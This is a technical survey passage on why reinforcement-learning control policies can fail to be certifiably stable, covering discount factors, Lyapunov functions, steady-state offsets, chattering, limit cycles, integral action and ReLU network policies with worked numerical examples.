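A policy's discounted cost can be finite even if the system slowly moves away from the goal. *Data-driven optimal control via linear programming* (2023) shows that a linear policy has finite discounted quadratic cost exactly when every eigenvalue of the closed loop has absolute value below 1/√γ. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the same for policies that add random noise to a linear rule. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1.005, so a closed loop whose deviation from the goal doubles every 140 steps still has a finite cost.

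A finite cost doesn't make a policy optimal, but in the example with one state variable and γ = 0.25, an unstable policy has a strictly lower cost than any stable one. A more common problem may be that stable and unstable policies have almost the same cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066. Suppose a pole falls over at step 500 and costs 1 per step from then on. This adds 0.66 to the total cost, while a pole that is down from the start costs 100. A policy that costs 0.7 less on the first step but drops the pole at step 500 therefore has a lower total cost than one that balances the pole forever. Even if the best policy is stable, noise in training can easily hide a difference this small.

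De Brusse and colleagues found that a stabilizing policy can have nearly the same discounted cost as the optimal one. For their two-variable system, they computed the stabilizing linear policy closest to the optimal policy. Its cost was within 0.1% of the optimum for every γ, including those for which the optimal policy is unstable. Another of their methods, which minimizes an upper bound on the cost, gave stabilizing policies whose cost was up to 30% higher. In the example with one state variable, the stabilizing policy u = −1.01x has a cost 4.5% above the optimum at γ = 0.25.

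Discounting also flattens J far from the goal. If each step costs 1 until the system reaches the goal and nothing afterwards, a state T steps away has J = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). J still falls at every step, but only by γᵀ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, it falls by 0.0066 from a value of about 99. A critic would need to be accurate to better than one part in 10,000 to show this decrease reliably.

Finite training episodes omit all costs after the cut-off. The Half-Cheetah task that Vernade and colleagues use rewards the robot for running as far as possible within a time limit. In the earlier closed loop, the deviation starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step. With a cost of x² and γ = 0.99, the discounted total over an unlimited time is infinite, because the cost grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Over a 200-step episode, the total is about 0.0006. Some training programs use the critic to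 estimate the costs after the cut-off, but the critic was trained on the same short episodes.

A finite horizon does not always cause this problem. *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* constructs a Lyapunov function for a controller that solves a new finite-horizon problem at every step. The controller's horizon therefore moves forward with the system, whereas an episode ends at a fixed time.

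Many rewards are also bounded, which further weakens the penalty for instability. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the discounted total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), however fast the state grows.

### What guarantees stability

Postoyan and colleagues prove that a large enough γ ensures a form of stability for general nonlinear systems under two kinds of assumption. The first, controllability, requires that suitable actions can bring the system to the goal at a reasonable cost. The second, detectability, requires roughly that the system can't stay away from the goal without incurring a cost. A cost based only on a pole's angle, for instance, would not meet this requirement, because the cart could slowly roll away without increasing the cost. Under these assumptions, for any bounded set of starting states and any neighbourhood of the goal, there is a γ below 1 for which the optimal policy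 brings the system from that set into that neighbourhood. Convergence to the goal itself needs stronger assumptions.

Gaitsgory and colleagues give a condition with explicit numbers. Suppose that J(x) is at most C times the smallest stage cost that any action can give at x. If C is less than 1/(1 − γ), the stage cost is always greater than (1 − γ)J, so J is a Lyapunov function and the optimal policy is stable. One can bound C without knowing the optimal policy. Suppose that from every state, some sequence of actions keeps the cost after k steps below Mσᵏ times the smallest cost available at the start, with σ less than 1. The number M allows for a temporary rise in cost, and σ sets how fast it then falls. The condition becomes

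1/(1 − γ) > 1 + (M − 1)/(1 − σ)

With M = 4 and a cost that falls by 10% per step, the right side is 31, so γ must exceed 0.968. If the cost falls by only 1% per step, the right side is 301 and γ must exceed 0.9967.

The condition C < 1/(1 − γ) is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In Gaitsgory and colleagues' system, it holds only for γ above 0.846, although the policy is stable from 0.311.

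Zanon and Gros (2021), in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, close this gap by adding a correction λ(x) to J. Their conditions also cover costs that are not lowest at the goal. They require, at every permitted state and action with next state x⁺,

- ℓ + λ(x) − γλ(x⁺) ≥ ρ(‖x‖)
- ℓ + λ(x) − λ(x⁺) − (1 − γ)J(x⁺) ≥ ρ(‖x‖)

Here J is the optimal value function, ℓ is the stage cost of the action considered, and ρ is zero at zero and increases with distance from the goal. If both inequalities hold, J + λ is a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy, because the first inequality makes it positive away from the goal and the second makes it decrease. The proof also assumes that the permitted states and actions form a closed, bounded set, that λ and J are bounded, and that both are zero and continuous at the goal.

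Earlier work on dissipativity, the name for inequalities of this type, used only the first inequality, which is not enough for stability. If the stage cost is positive away from the goal, λ = 0 satisfies the first inequality for every γ, including those for which the optimal policy is unstable. The second inequality with λ = 0 is too strict. On Gaitsgory and colleagues' system, it holds only for γ above 0.935, because it must also hold for actions that the policy never takes.

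With a suitable λ, the two inequalities together hold down to γ = 0.3109, the true limit for this system. At γ = 0.334, where J rises at some states, Zanon and Gros found a negative correction:

| Function | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4.10 | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| λ | −3.95 | −2.54 | −2.77 |
| J + λ | 0.154 | 0.126 | 0.091 |

The correction removes more than 95% of J. What remains is a Lyapunov function with a slightly different shape.

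Zanon and Gros also show that, under their conditions, the discounted problem has the same optimal policy as an undiscounted one with stage cost ℓ − (1 − γ)J(x⁺). The higher the future cost J(x⁺) from the next state, the more discounting subtracts from the present stage cost. If it subtracts too much, an unstable policy can become optimal.

*Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory* (2022) extends these conditions to random systems, where the probability distribution of the state converges instead of the state itself. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues prove in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) that if γ is close enough to 1, the state of a system with random disturbances keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the goal.

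Another way to get stability is to change the cost. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a control Lyapunov function W, which some action can lower at every state. Their basic cost is W plus a penalty whenever W falls by less than a chosen fraction λ (here a number, not the correction above). Actions that always lower W by at least this fraction have a total discounted cost of at most W/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), so the optimal J is no larger than that. W is therefore at least (1 − γ + γλ)J, which is greater than (1 − γ)J. Since the stage cost is at least W, it also exceeds (1 − γ)J, so the optimal policy is stable for every γ between 0 and 1.

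The guarantee weakens once they add a cost on actions and use the bounded rewards common in practice. The condition on γ then returns, and it depends on λ and on a ratio r, which compares a lower bound on the state cost with an upper bound on the stage cost under a known stabilizing policy:

γ > (1 − r)/(1 − r(1 − λ))

With r = 0.5, γ must exceed 0.909 if W can fall by 10% per step and 0.9901 if it can fall by only 1%. Olkin and colleagues trained a policy with these rewards for a mass moving along a line, and its trajectories from 2,000 starting states stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a humanoid robot to walk. This approach needs a control Lyapunov function before training starts, so it doesn't help someone who receives a finished policy trained on another reward.

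All of these theorems assume an optimal policy, which training rarely finds. Gaitsgory and colleagues show that a policy with some error is still stable if, at each state x, the cost of its action plus the discounted optimal cost J from the next state exceeds J(x) by less than δJ(x), for any δ below 1/C − (1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and C = 20, this limit on δ is 4%. If the error doesn't shrink with J near the goal, their theorem guarantees only convergence to a neighbourhood of the goal. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Postoyan and colleagues, 2024) gives stability guarantees for policies produced by policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy. These guarantees hold even if the initial policy is unstable.

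### Is γ = 0.99 close enough to 1?

Practitioners commonly set γ to 0.99 or more, far above the thresholds of 1/3 and 0.12 in the examples. But the systems in those examples change a great deal in a single step, whereas a robot's policy may act 100 times a second. At that rate, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 100 steps, or one second.

For a system with one state variable, the Riccati equation gives the exact condition. If the next state is ax + bu with a > 1 and the cost is x² + ru², the optimal policy is unstable when

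γb²/r ≤ (a − 1)(1 − γa)

With a = 2 and b = r = 1, this gives γ ≤ 1/3 again. If γ is at least 1/a, the right side is zero or negative, and the policy is stable however heavily the reward penalizes actions. When the uncontrolled system grows slowly, the discount horizon should therefore be at least as long as the system takes to grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7.

In one example system, the deviation grows at a rate of 0.5 per second without control, and the cost is x² + 10u². The table gives the optimal closed loop for three choices of γ and control rate.

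| Actions per second | γ | Horizon | System | Optimal closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 s | 1.005x + 0.01u | 1.0019x |
| 100 | 0.999 | 10 s | 1.005x + 0.01u | 0.9950x |
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 s | 1.05x + 0.1u | 0.953x |

In the first row, γ = 0.99 makes an unstable policy optimal, and the deviation grows about 6.5-fold in ten seconds. The third row has the same γ and essentially the same physical system, but its policy is stable because each step is ten times as long.

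*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in continuous time. If the discount weight falls as e^(−t/τ), the closed loop's growth rates are those of an equivalent undiscounted problem plus 1/(2τ), which is 0.5 per second when τ = 1 second. A stable solution exists only if τ is large enough.

Even so, γ = 0.99 makes an unstable policy optimal in this family only if the uncontrolled growth is slow and actions are heavily penalized. With a cost of x² + u² instead of x² + 10u², the policy in the first row would be stable. The formula allows an unstable optimal policy at γ = 0.99 only when growth is below 1% per step, and the deviation of a metre-long pendulum balanced upright grows by about 3% per step at 100 steps per second. For tasks like this, discounting is unlikely to make a trained policy unstable. It is much more likely to prevent J from being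 a Lyapunov function. In De Brusse and colleagues' system, J is a Lyapunov function only if γ is at least 0.97, even though the closed loop settles within a few steps. A cost that is zero away from the goal can rule out J at any γ below 1.

Training with a larger γ has a drawback too, because it may converge slowly. Gaitsgory and colleagues note that discounting makes the dynamic programming operator a contraction, which simplifies the numerical solution. Each update of this contraction multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the error may shrink very slowly when γ is close to 1.

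Someone certifying a finished policy can choose a new γ without retraining the policy. The Bellman equation above holds for a fixed policy with any γ and any stage cost, so one can simulate the closed loop and add up its costs without discounting. If the sum is finite and continuous, and only the goal has zero cost, the sum is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by exactly the stage cost at each step. For the trajectory from (1, 0) above, the undiscounted totals are 51.3, 49.3 and 2.1, so the rise at step 1 disappears. The method fails if the policy brings the system to rest slightly away from the goal or keeps it moving around the goal, because the costs then never fall to zero and the sum is infinite.

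## Why do trained policies settle near the goal and not at it?

Many trained policies bring a system close to the goal, then hold it slightly to one side or keep it moving back and forth across the goal. Either way, no Lyapunov function for the goal can exist, even if the policy earns nearly the maximum reward. The goal is an equilibrium only if the network outputs exactly the right action there, and a network can be roughly right over a wide range of states without meeting that condition.

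### Coming to rest beside the goal

The holding action is the action that keeps a system at its goal. It is zero for a cart on a level track, but it is often nonzero. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot climbing a slope, which needs a constant drive force to balance gravity. If the force is proportional to the error in speed, it can be nonzero only while an error remains, so the robot climbs a little too slowly. A trained network could output the right force at zero error, but training fits the network to many states at once, so its output at the goal is usually slightly off.

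Take the system from the previous section, where one step leads from x to 2x + u. With γ = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the state by 0.72 at each step. Suppose the network outputs the optimal action plus a constant error of 0.05. The closed loop is then

g(x) = 0.72x + 0.05

From 0, the state moves to 0.05, then to 0.086 and 0.112, and settles where x = 0.72x + 0.05, at 0.05/0.28, or about 0.18. This constant error in the state, called a steady-state offset, is more than three times the action error. Stronger feedback would shrink it. The optimal policy for γ = 1 multiplies the state by 0.38, so the same action error would leave an offset of 0.08. Discounting can therefore enlarge an offset, although it doesn't cause this one.

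No function V can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for the goal here, because at the resting point the next state is the same state and V cannot fall. Checking a smaller region that leaves out the resting point doesn't help. The state 0, where V is zero, moves to 0.05, where V must be positive. By continuity, V also rises from states very close to 0. For example, V = x² fails to fall anywhere between −0.03 and 0.18. A learner could add counterexamples from this interval forever without finding a valid V.

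One reply is that the closed loop does converge, but to a point other than the goal. If y is the distance from that resting point, each step maps y to 0.72y, so V = y² falls by 48% per step. One can therefore find the resting point first, by simulating the closed loop until it stops or by solving g(x) = x, and then certify that point. The user can decide whether 0.18 is close enough to the goal.

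This works well for a single goal and a known system, although the verifier must still exclude a tiny ball around the computed resting point because of small numerical error. A policy that must hold many targets has a separate resting point for each, and these points move whenever the dynamics change. For example, if the simulator omits a constant force that adds 0.05 to the state at each step, the real closed loop is again 0.72x + 0.05, even if the network's action at the goal was perfect in simulation.

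### Why training tolerates a small error

A quadratic cost is nearly flat around zero, so small errors add little to it. In the example, with a cost of x² + u², the optimal policy's total discounted cost from x = 1 is 3.56, and the constant action error adds only 0.014, or 0.4%. The offset is proportional to the error, but the extra cost is proportional to the error squared, so making the offset ten times smaller makes the extra cost a hundred times smaller. A difference that small is easily lost in the noise of the returns estimated during training.

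Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured this on two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car must keep a set distance behind another car driving at constant speed. In the other, it must move to the centre of the next lane. They trained policies with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and compared them with a numerical optimizer that knows the dynamics.

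| Method and cost | Offset, car following | Offset, lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, quadratic | 0.00000045 m | 0.0000024 m |
| DDPG, quadratic | 0.27 m | 0.023 m |
| DDPG, absolute value | 0.0029 m | 0.000055 m |
| DDPG, quadratic plus accumulated error | 0.0073 m | 0.00018 m |

In car following, the total quadratic cost was 9.24 for DDPG and 9.12 for the optimizer, a difference of 1.3%. With the weights used in that cost, staying 0.27 m off target for a whole 600-step episode adds only about 0.065.

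The absolute-value cost has the same slope at every error size, so reducing a small error lowers the cost as much as reducing a large one by the same amount. In car following, it reduced the offset about 90-fold but produced sharp peaks in how fast the acceleration changed. The last row of the table uses a quadratic cost with an extra penalty on the error accumulated late in the episode, which gave smoother control. When Wang and colleagues accumulated the error from the first step, training became very slow and sometimes failed to converge.

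Some rewards don't distinguish small errors from zero error. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to hold the roll and pitch angles of a small aircraft. The policy earned the full reward for each angle within 3° of its target, so a 2° error earned as much as no error. They report that wider tolerances generally speed up learning but make tracking less accurate.

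A reward for progress can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the height of the plasma in a fusion device. The reward at each step is the reduction in distance from the target. A policy that stops 5 mm short loses 5 mm worth of reward once, then receives zero at every later step, just as it would at the target.

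Penalties on actions can even make an offset optimal. Suppose a constant force changes the example to 2x + u − 0.1, again with a cost of x² + u². Holding the state at 0 requires u = 0.1, for a cost of 0.01 per step. Holding it at 0.05 requires u = 0.05, for a cost of 0.005. With little or no discounting, the optimal policy therefore holds the state at 0.05, and better training would not move it to the goal. The designer can avoid this by penalizing changes in the action instead of its size, because a constant action then incurs no penalty.

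### Switching back and forth

Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u, and the policy always pushes towards the goal at full strength, with u = −1 when x is positive and u = 1 when x is negative. The state moves from 0.03 to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and alternates between the two forever, which is called chattering. A Lyapunov function V would need V(−0.07) < V(0.03) for one step and V(0.03) < V(−0.07) for the next, which is impossible.

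Every other nonzero state between −0.1 and 0.1 is also part of a two-step cycle. If the policy outputs zero exactly at the goal, the goal is an equilibrium but not a stable one, because a state at 0.001 moves to −0.099 in the next step. If the policy acts ten times as often, the motion becomes ten times smaller but doesn't stop.

Full-strength policies like this are called bang-bang. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why training often produces them. They consider a system in continuous time whose state changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)u, with u between −1 and 1. According to a standard optimality condition, Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximizes

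r(x) − c(u) + p·(a(x) + b(x)u)

Here r is the reward for the state, c is the cost of the action, and p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. If actions cost nothing, this expression is linear in u, so it is largest at u = 1 when p·b(x) is positive and at u = −1 when it is negative. When it is zero, the condition doesn't determine the action. A cost of |u| adds a third choice, u = 0, while a cost of u² generally leads to intermediate actions.

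For four algorithms, Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual policies, which can output any action in the range, with policies restricted to the two extremes. On simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, the restricted policies generally performed about as well. On several tasks, the ordinary policies had also learned to use mostly extreme actions.

Bang-bang policies don't always chatter at the goal, though. In a cart-pole swing-up task whose reward penalizes actions, the ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to balance it. The policy restricted to extreme actions also swung the pole up and stabilized it, but it kept incurring the penalty because it could not make its actions smaller.

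### Limit cycles

A smooth policy can also fail to settle if it reacts too strongly near the goal. One example is the same system with u = −tanh(25x). Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and many policy networks use it as their last operation to keep actions within limits. Close to the goal, tanh(25x) is about 25x, so each step multiplies the state by about 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The state overshoots the goal and lands further away on the other side. Far from the goal, the action levels off, and each step brings the state about 0.1 closer. The trajectory ends up alternating between about 0.036 and −0.036, the nonzero solutions of x = 0.05 tanh(25x).

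This is a limit cycle because it is isolated and nearby trajectories converge to it. It rules out a Lyapunov function for the same reason chattering does. With u = −tanh(kx), the closed loop would converge to the goal for any positive k below 20, such as k = 10.

Delays can cause similar oscillations. In the first flights by Bøhn and colleagues, the aircraft's pitch oscillated so strongly that they had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it in the air. The simulator had shown no such oscillation. They estimated that the real system took about 10 ms to carry out an action, but training the policy with a 100 ms delay almost eliminated the oscillation.

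A policy with a high average return can still have periodic orbits that stay away from the goal. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) gives computer-assisted proofs of such orbits for some simple pendulum policies written as short formulas. These orbits quickly accumulate large penalties, yet their presence did not correlate with mean return over many episodes. Deep networks seemed less prone to them in the experiments.

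### Measuring whether trajectories settle

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Lyapunov exponents to study the motion that trained policies produce. Despite the name, a Lyapunov exponent is not a Lyapunov function. It is the average rate at which two trajectories with almost the same starting state move apart:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(distance after t steps / distance at the start)

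The limit is for very small starting distances and long times. The trajectories approach each other if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. When λ is positive and the motion stays within a bounded region, the motion is chaotic.

A system with a negative Lyapunov exponent can still settle away from the goal. The closed loops 0.72x and 0.72x + 0.05 both have λ = ln 0.72 = −0.33, but only the first settles at 0. The limit cycle above also has a negative exponent, about −1.4. The chattering policy has λ = 0 because nearby states stay the same distance apart. A positive exponent is more informative because trajectories that converge to an asymptotically stable equilibrium of a smooth closed loop cannot keep separating.

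Young and Pugeault tested SAC (soft actor-critic), TD3 (an improved DDPG) and DreamerV3 on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. SAC and TD3 are actor-critic methods, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the dynamics and trains its policy on predicted trajectories. The researchers trained three policies for each algorithm and task and followed small perturbations for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states.

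On the three simplest tasks (moving a point to a target, balancing a pole and swinging it up), SAC and TD3 gave negative Lyapunov exponents, while DreamerV3 gave positive ones. DreamerV3's trajectories kept circling within a region of high reward instead of converging to a single state. The states on neighbouring trajectories kept moving apart, but the rewards converged, so the separation had little effect on reward.

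SAC and TD3 trained for five million steps and DreamerV3 for only one million, so the comparison does not prove that DreamerV3 is inherently worse. DreamerV3's network also has a memory, so its action depends on more than the current physical state. A Lyapunov function for it would need to include that memory.

Young and Pugeault also tried to remedy this by using DreamerV3's learned model to predict several possible futures and penalizing the spread between them. The table shows four of the tasks, where the maximum reward is 1,000.

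| Task | Reward | Exponent | Reward with penalty | Exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 869.5 | 0.033 | 880.5 | −0.028 |
| Balance pole | 978.6 | 0.025 | 970.5 | 0.023 |
| Swing up pole | 781.4 | 0.015 | 866.4 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973.0 | 0.169 | 961.6 | 0.065 |

Without the penalty, DreamerV3 earned almost 98% of the maximum reward on the pole-balancing task, but small differences between states doubled about every 28 steps. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast such differences grow, became negative with the penalty only in the point task. In the swing-up task, it rose with the penalty.

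Policies trained with all three algorithms had positive Lyapunov exponents on the walking and running tasks. Those tasks have no goal state at which to stay still, so a Lyapunov function for an equilibrium would be the wrong certificate even for a perfect policy. The standing task is more worrying because the walker could in principle stand still.

### Removing an offset

If the dynamics are known, the easiest fix is to add a constant to the policy's output, as Dai and colleagues do in joint training. In the first example, this means subtracting 0.05 from every action. This needs no retraining, but it changes the action at every state, so the corrected policy needs testing again. The correction also fails if the real holding action differs from the one in the model.

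Control engineers usually remove offsets with integral action, which doesn't require knowing the holding action. They add up the error over time and feed the sum back into the action. With the sum η and a gain k, the first example becomes

- next x = 0.72x + 0.05 − kη
- next η = η + x

If the system comes to rest, η is constant, so x must be zero for any constant error in the action. The sum η settles at 0.05/k, which supplies the missing correction.

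Adding the integral makes the system slower. The best choice here, k ≈ 0.02, gives eigenvalues of 0.86, compared with 0.72 without the integral. If k reaches 0.28, the closed loop is no longer asymptotically stable. Each integral also adds a state variable that the certificate has to cover, which makes verification harder.

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, built integral action into the policy. Their network has two outputs for each action, and the system receives the first plus a running sum of the second. When this total exceeds the actuator's limits, they reduce the running sum so that it doesn't keep growing.

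They trained 550 policies with this structure and 550 with standard DDPG on each of two simulated tasks, controlling the voltage of a small power grid and the current in an electric motor. The table compares the best policy of each type with a classical PI controller, which acts on the present error and its running sum. The score averages the square roots of the normalized errors over 20 constant loads or targets, leaving out the first steps after each change.

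| Task | DDPG | DDPG with integral action | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor current | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

Integral action cut the score by 48% on the grid and 62% on the motor. Because the score uses square roots, the errors probably fell by more. On the motor, the PI controller was still far more accurate than the policies. Weber and colleagues had tuned the training settings only for the grid task, which may explain part of the gap. Policies with integral action also learned more slowly, and their results varied more. On the motor, the median policy with integral action was slightly worse than the median without it, so the benefit appeared only among the best policies.

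In plasma simulations by Xing and colleagues, adding an integral term reduced the time-weighted position error from 14.14 to 3.06, in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s², but raised the average coil voltage from 24.4 to 30.3 V and the settling time from 10 to 19 ms. They tested on a different simulated plasma discharge from the one used for training. On the same test, an LQR controller without an integral term had such a large offset that it never settled within 5 mm of the target, so mismatched dynamics cause offsets in classical controllers too. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) also reports that giving the policy the average past error as an input considerably reduced the offset in plasma current.

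Offsets are not inevitable. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, tested four learning algorithms on models of a chemical reactor and of two masses joined by a spring. They penalized accumulated error during training, and all four algorithms reached a steady-state error of 0.00. That figure has only two decimals, so it doesn't prove that the goal is an exact equilibrium. The learned policies also had narrow stability margins. On the two masses, an 18% to 39% increase in feedback strength would destabilize them, whereas the classical controller could tolerate an 11-fold increase.

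Bøhn and colleagues had less success with flight control. Their policy already received a sum of past errors, but the sum lost 1% of its value at each step. If the error is constant, such a sum settles at 100 times that error, so it can stop changing before the error reaches zero. They tried a sum with slower decay, one with no decay, separate integration with learned gains, a different reward, and training with disturbances. Some of these reduced the offset, but none eliminated it.

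The sum without decay failed, which is surprising because its closed loop can come to rest only at zero error. If an offset persists, the sum must keep growing while the policy no longer responds to it, so the closed loop has no equilibrium to certify. Bøhn and colleagues suspect something like this happened, since the tanh functions in their network level off for large inputs. The simulator had shown no consistent offset, so the policy may have learned to use the sum in a way that worked only there.

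Shifting the target from outside the policy did work. Bøhn and colleagues estimated the offset in flight and added a matching correction to the target angles, which fully compensated for the offset. *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automates this idea with an outer PID controller, which uses the error, its sum and its rate of change to give the policy a false goal. On a real quadcopter with a target roll angle of 5°, the policy reached the target with this outer controller but not without it.

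An outer loop can correct a finished policy without changing the network's weights, provided that the policy takes its target as an input. In the example with an offset of 0.18, the loop should move the goal to −0.039 so that the state rests at the true goal. Moving the goal by the whole offset, to −0.18, would make the state rest at −0.64. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that the resting point moves by about as much as the goal does, which is not true here.

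Some tasks don't need any of these remedies. *Physical AI* points out that robots in contact with objects often work with a position error so that they can control force, and that legged robots work with a periodic error to reduce impacts and energy use. The designer may then prefer a certificate for a neighbourhood of the goal.

### Smoothing the actions

Most recent remedies for rapid oscillation add a penalty during training. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the difference between successive actions and increases the penalty gradually, so that the policy can learn the task first. This substantially reduced oscillation in simulation and on hardware without making the policy worse at its task.

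*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) combines a penalty on second-order differences in the actions with a term that keeps each action close to a prediction from the preceding state. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) penalize third-order differences in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This gave the smoothest actions on four benchmark tasks with competitive returns, and it reduced equipment switching in a building's heating and cooling system by 60%.

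Another approach smooths the critic. If the critic's gradient points in different directions at neighbouring states, the actor learns very different actions for those states. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) reports that changing only the critic made actions about as smooth as penalizing the policy did.

All of these methods act during training, so they cannot help someone who has to certify a policy without retraining it. They can also reduce performance. In Seyde and colleagues' experiments, penalties on large actions discouraged exploration. When rewards were rare, ordinary policies trained with such a penalty earned no reward on tasks they solved without it. On a four-legged running task, penalizing large actions and changes between actions made the actions smoother but sometimes lowered the return.

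Smoothing can also enlarge an offset. If the earlier system x + 0.1u uses u = −tanh(cx) plus a constant error of 0.05, it rests where tanh(cx) = 0.05, at about x = 0.05/c. Lowering c from 25 to 10 ends the oscillation and leaves an offset of 0.005. Lowering c to 2 makes the actions smoother still but increases the offset to 0.025.

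## What do ReLU layers and action limits do near the equilibrium?

ReLU layers and action limits can both make the closed loop follow different linear rules on the two sides of the goal. This can make a policy hard to certify even if it holds the system exactly at the goal.

### A closed loop made of pieces

Within each of its regions, a ReLU policy has the form π(x) = Kx + k, where K is a matrix and k is a constant vector. It is therefore piecewise affine, and clipping its actions at the actuator's limits keeps it so. Schwan and colleagues write the clipping itself with ReLU units. For limits of −1 and 1, the formula is

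clip(u) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(u + 1))

With u = 3, for example, the inner unit outputs 4 and the outer one outputs 0, so the result is 1. A ReLU policy with clipped actions is thus a slightly larger ReLU network. If the dynamics are linear, with next state Ax + Bu, the closed loop on each piece is

g(x) = (A + BK)x + Bk

which makes the closed loop piecewise affine too.

If the goal lies strictly inside one piece, the constant Bk is zero there because g(0) = 0, so the closed loop is linear near the goal. The goal is then asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1. Chen and colleagues, who search for quadratic certificates for fixed ReLU policies, applied this test to a network with three layers of ten units and found that both eigenvalues had absolute value 0.54. The result is exact, but they used it only within 0.0172 of the goal in each coordinate,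 while the state variables could range from −5 to 5.

A boundary between pieces rarely passes through the goal by chance, because each unit's bias shifts its boundary. But when the holding action is zero, one way to prevent a steady-state offset is to set every bias in the ReLU network to zero, so that the network outputs zero at the goal. This also makes the boundary of every first-layer unit pass through the goal.

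### When the goal lies on a boundary

For the system with next state 2x + u, the policy u = −2.5x − ReLU(x) multiplies positive states by −1.5 and negative states by −0.5. The sign changes at every step, so the two factors alternate and the state shrinks to 0.75 of its size every two steps. The equilibrium at x = 0 is therefore asymptotically stable, even though the factor of −1.5 alone would make it unstable.

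V = x² fails as a certificate because it increases at every step from a positive state. A function with a different slope on each side of zero works, namely V = x for positive x and V = 0.6|x| for negative x.

| Step | State x | x² | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1.125 | 1.27 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.32 | 0.5625 |

From a positive state, V falls from x to 0.6 × 1.5x = 0.9x. From a negative state, it falls from 0.6|x| to 0.5|x|. Any slope between 0.5 and 0.667 on the negative side would work.

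No polynomial can certify this closed loop. Near zero, a polynomial that is positive on both sides behaves like its lowest-order term, an even power of x. That term grows by a factor of at least 2.25 when x becomes −1.5x. A learner that searches only polynomials would therefore fail on a stable policy with a single ReLU unit.

Chen and colleagues use a second family of functions that can handle such cases. They let V be a quadratic function of the state and the next state together, so V has a separate formula on each piece of the closed loop. In this example,

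V(x) = x² + (4/3)g(x)²

equals 4x² for positive x and (4/3)x² for negative x. It falls by exactly 25% at every step.

With two or more state variables, the equilibrium can also be unstable even when the eigenvalues on every piece indicate stability. Suppose one step takes (x, y) to (u − 0.9y, x), and the policy is u = −1.5x + ReLU(x). The eigenvalues on both pieces have absolute value 0.949, so each piece would be stable if it applied everywhere. But from x = 0.17 and y = 1, the next values of x are −0.985, 1.32, 0.22, −1.30 and 1.75. The pattern repeats every three steps and grows by about 32% each time, so the equilibrium is unstable.

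### Action limits

Clipping can remove feedback near the goal. Suppose the next state is 2x + u − 1, the goal is x = 0, and actions are limited to between −1 and 1. The action that holds the state at the goal is 1, which is also the upper limit. If the network outputs 1.3 near the goal, clipping reduces this to 1, so the goal is an equilibrium. But the action stays at 1 for all nearby states, so the next state is 2x and any small deviation doubles at each step. No other policy could stabilize this goal either, because correcting a negative deviation would require an action above 1.

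In any linear system, if the clipped action is constant around the equilibrium, deviations follow the open-loop dynamics (the dynamics without feedback), and the eigenvalues of A alone decide local stability. A network can also produce a constant action without clipping. For instance, u = ReLU(−x − 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.1) is zero whenever x is within 0.1 of the goal. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, this policy has no Lyapunov function for the goal, although another policy might.

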